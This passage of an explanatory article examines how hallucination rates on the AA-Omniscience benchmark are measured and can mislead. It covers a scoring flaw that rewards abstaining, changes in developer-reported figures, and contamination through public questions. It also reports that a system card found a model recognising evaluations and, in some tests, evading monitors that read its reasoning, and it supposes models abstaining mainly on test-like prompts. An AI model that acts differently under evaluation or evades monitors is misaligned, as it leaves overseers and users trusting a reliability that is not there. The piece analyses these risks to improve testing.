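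This combination has no fixed confidence threshold for answering, because the hallucination rate depends on how many questions the model gets right. For a model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10%, another answer raises the index if the model is more than 53% sure of it. If the rate is 60%, the model has to be more than 71% sure. For a model with the results of Claude Fable 5.2, even an answer it is certain of doesn't help. Replacing an abstention with a right answer raises its accuracy, but it also makes errors a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right, which lowers the index slightly more. A developer who selected models by this part of the index could therefore reward them for abstaining on questions they can answer. The main score doesn't have this flaw.

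Developers pay attention to hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. OpenAI said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. These figures are comparable with those in the table only if the questions and the definition are the same. Rates can also change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Google may have trained the newer model to abstain, but the fall could have other causes.

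### Models that recognise a test

A worker who recognises gold questions can be careful on those alone, and an AI model might do the same with benchmarks. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, a finding Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

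A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and the finding isn't specifically about factual questions. But AA-Omniscience would be easy to tell apart from ordinary use, because few people ask for an obscure figure in a fixed format and add that no answer is better than a wrong one. If a model has learned to abstain mainly in response to such prompts, its hallucination rate on the benchmark will be lower than what users see. A tester could check this by putting the same questions into ordinary requests, without the instruction, and comparing how often the model abstains. Since removing the instruction could itself cause a difference, the tester would also need a version that keeps it but otherwise looks like ordinary use.

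A model may also have been trained on the questions. When Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026, it removed the 600 published questions from the original set. It keeps most of the new questions private and compares scores on the public and private parts. Across 86 models at the launch, the average difference was only 0.2 points. Since the new public questions had just come out, this mainly shows that the two parts were equally hard. If a later model did much better on the public part, that would suggest it had learned the answers.

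Developers could avoid both problems by having experts check a random sample of answers that a model has already given to real users, just as a requester can review work after submission. The model's answers could not depend on which ones would be checked. But experts would have to research each answer from scratch, and users would have to agree to let strangers read their conversations. If about 5% of answers are wrong, measuring that share to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 checks, and the developer would need a new sample for every version of the model.
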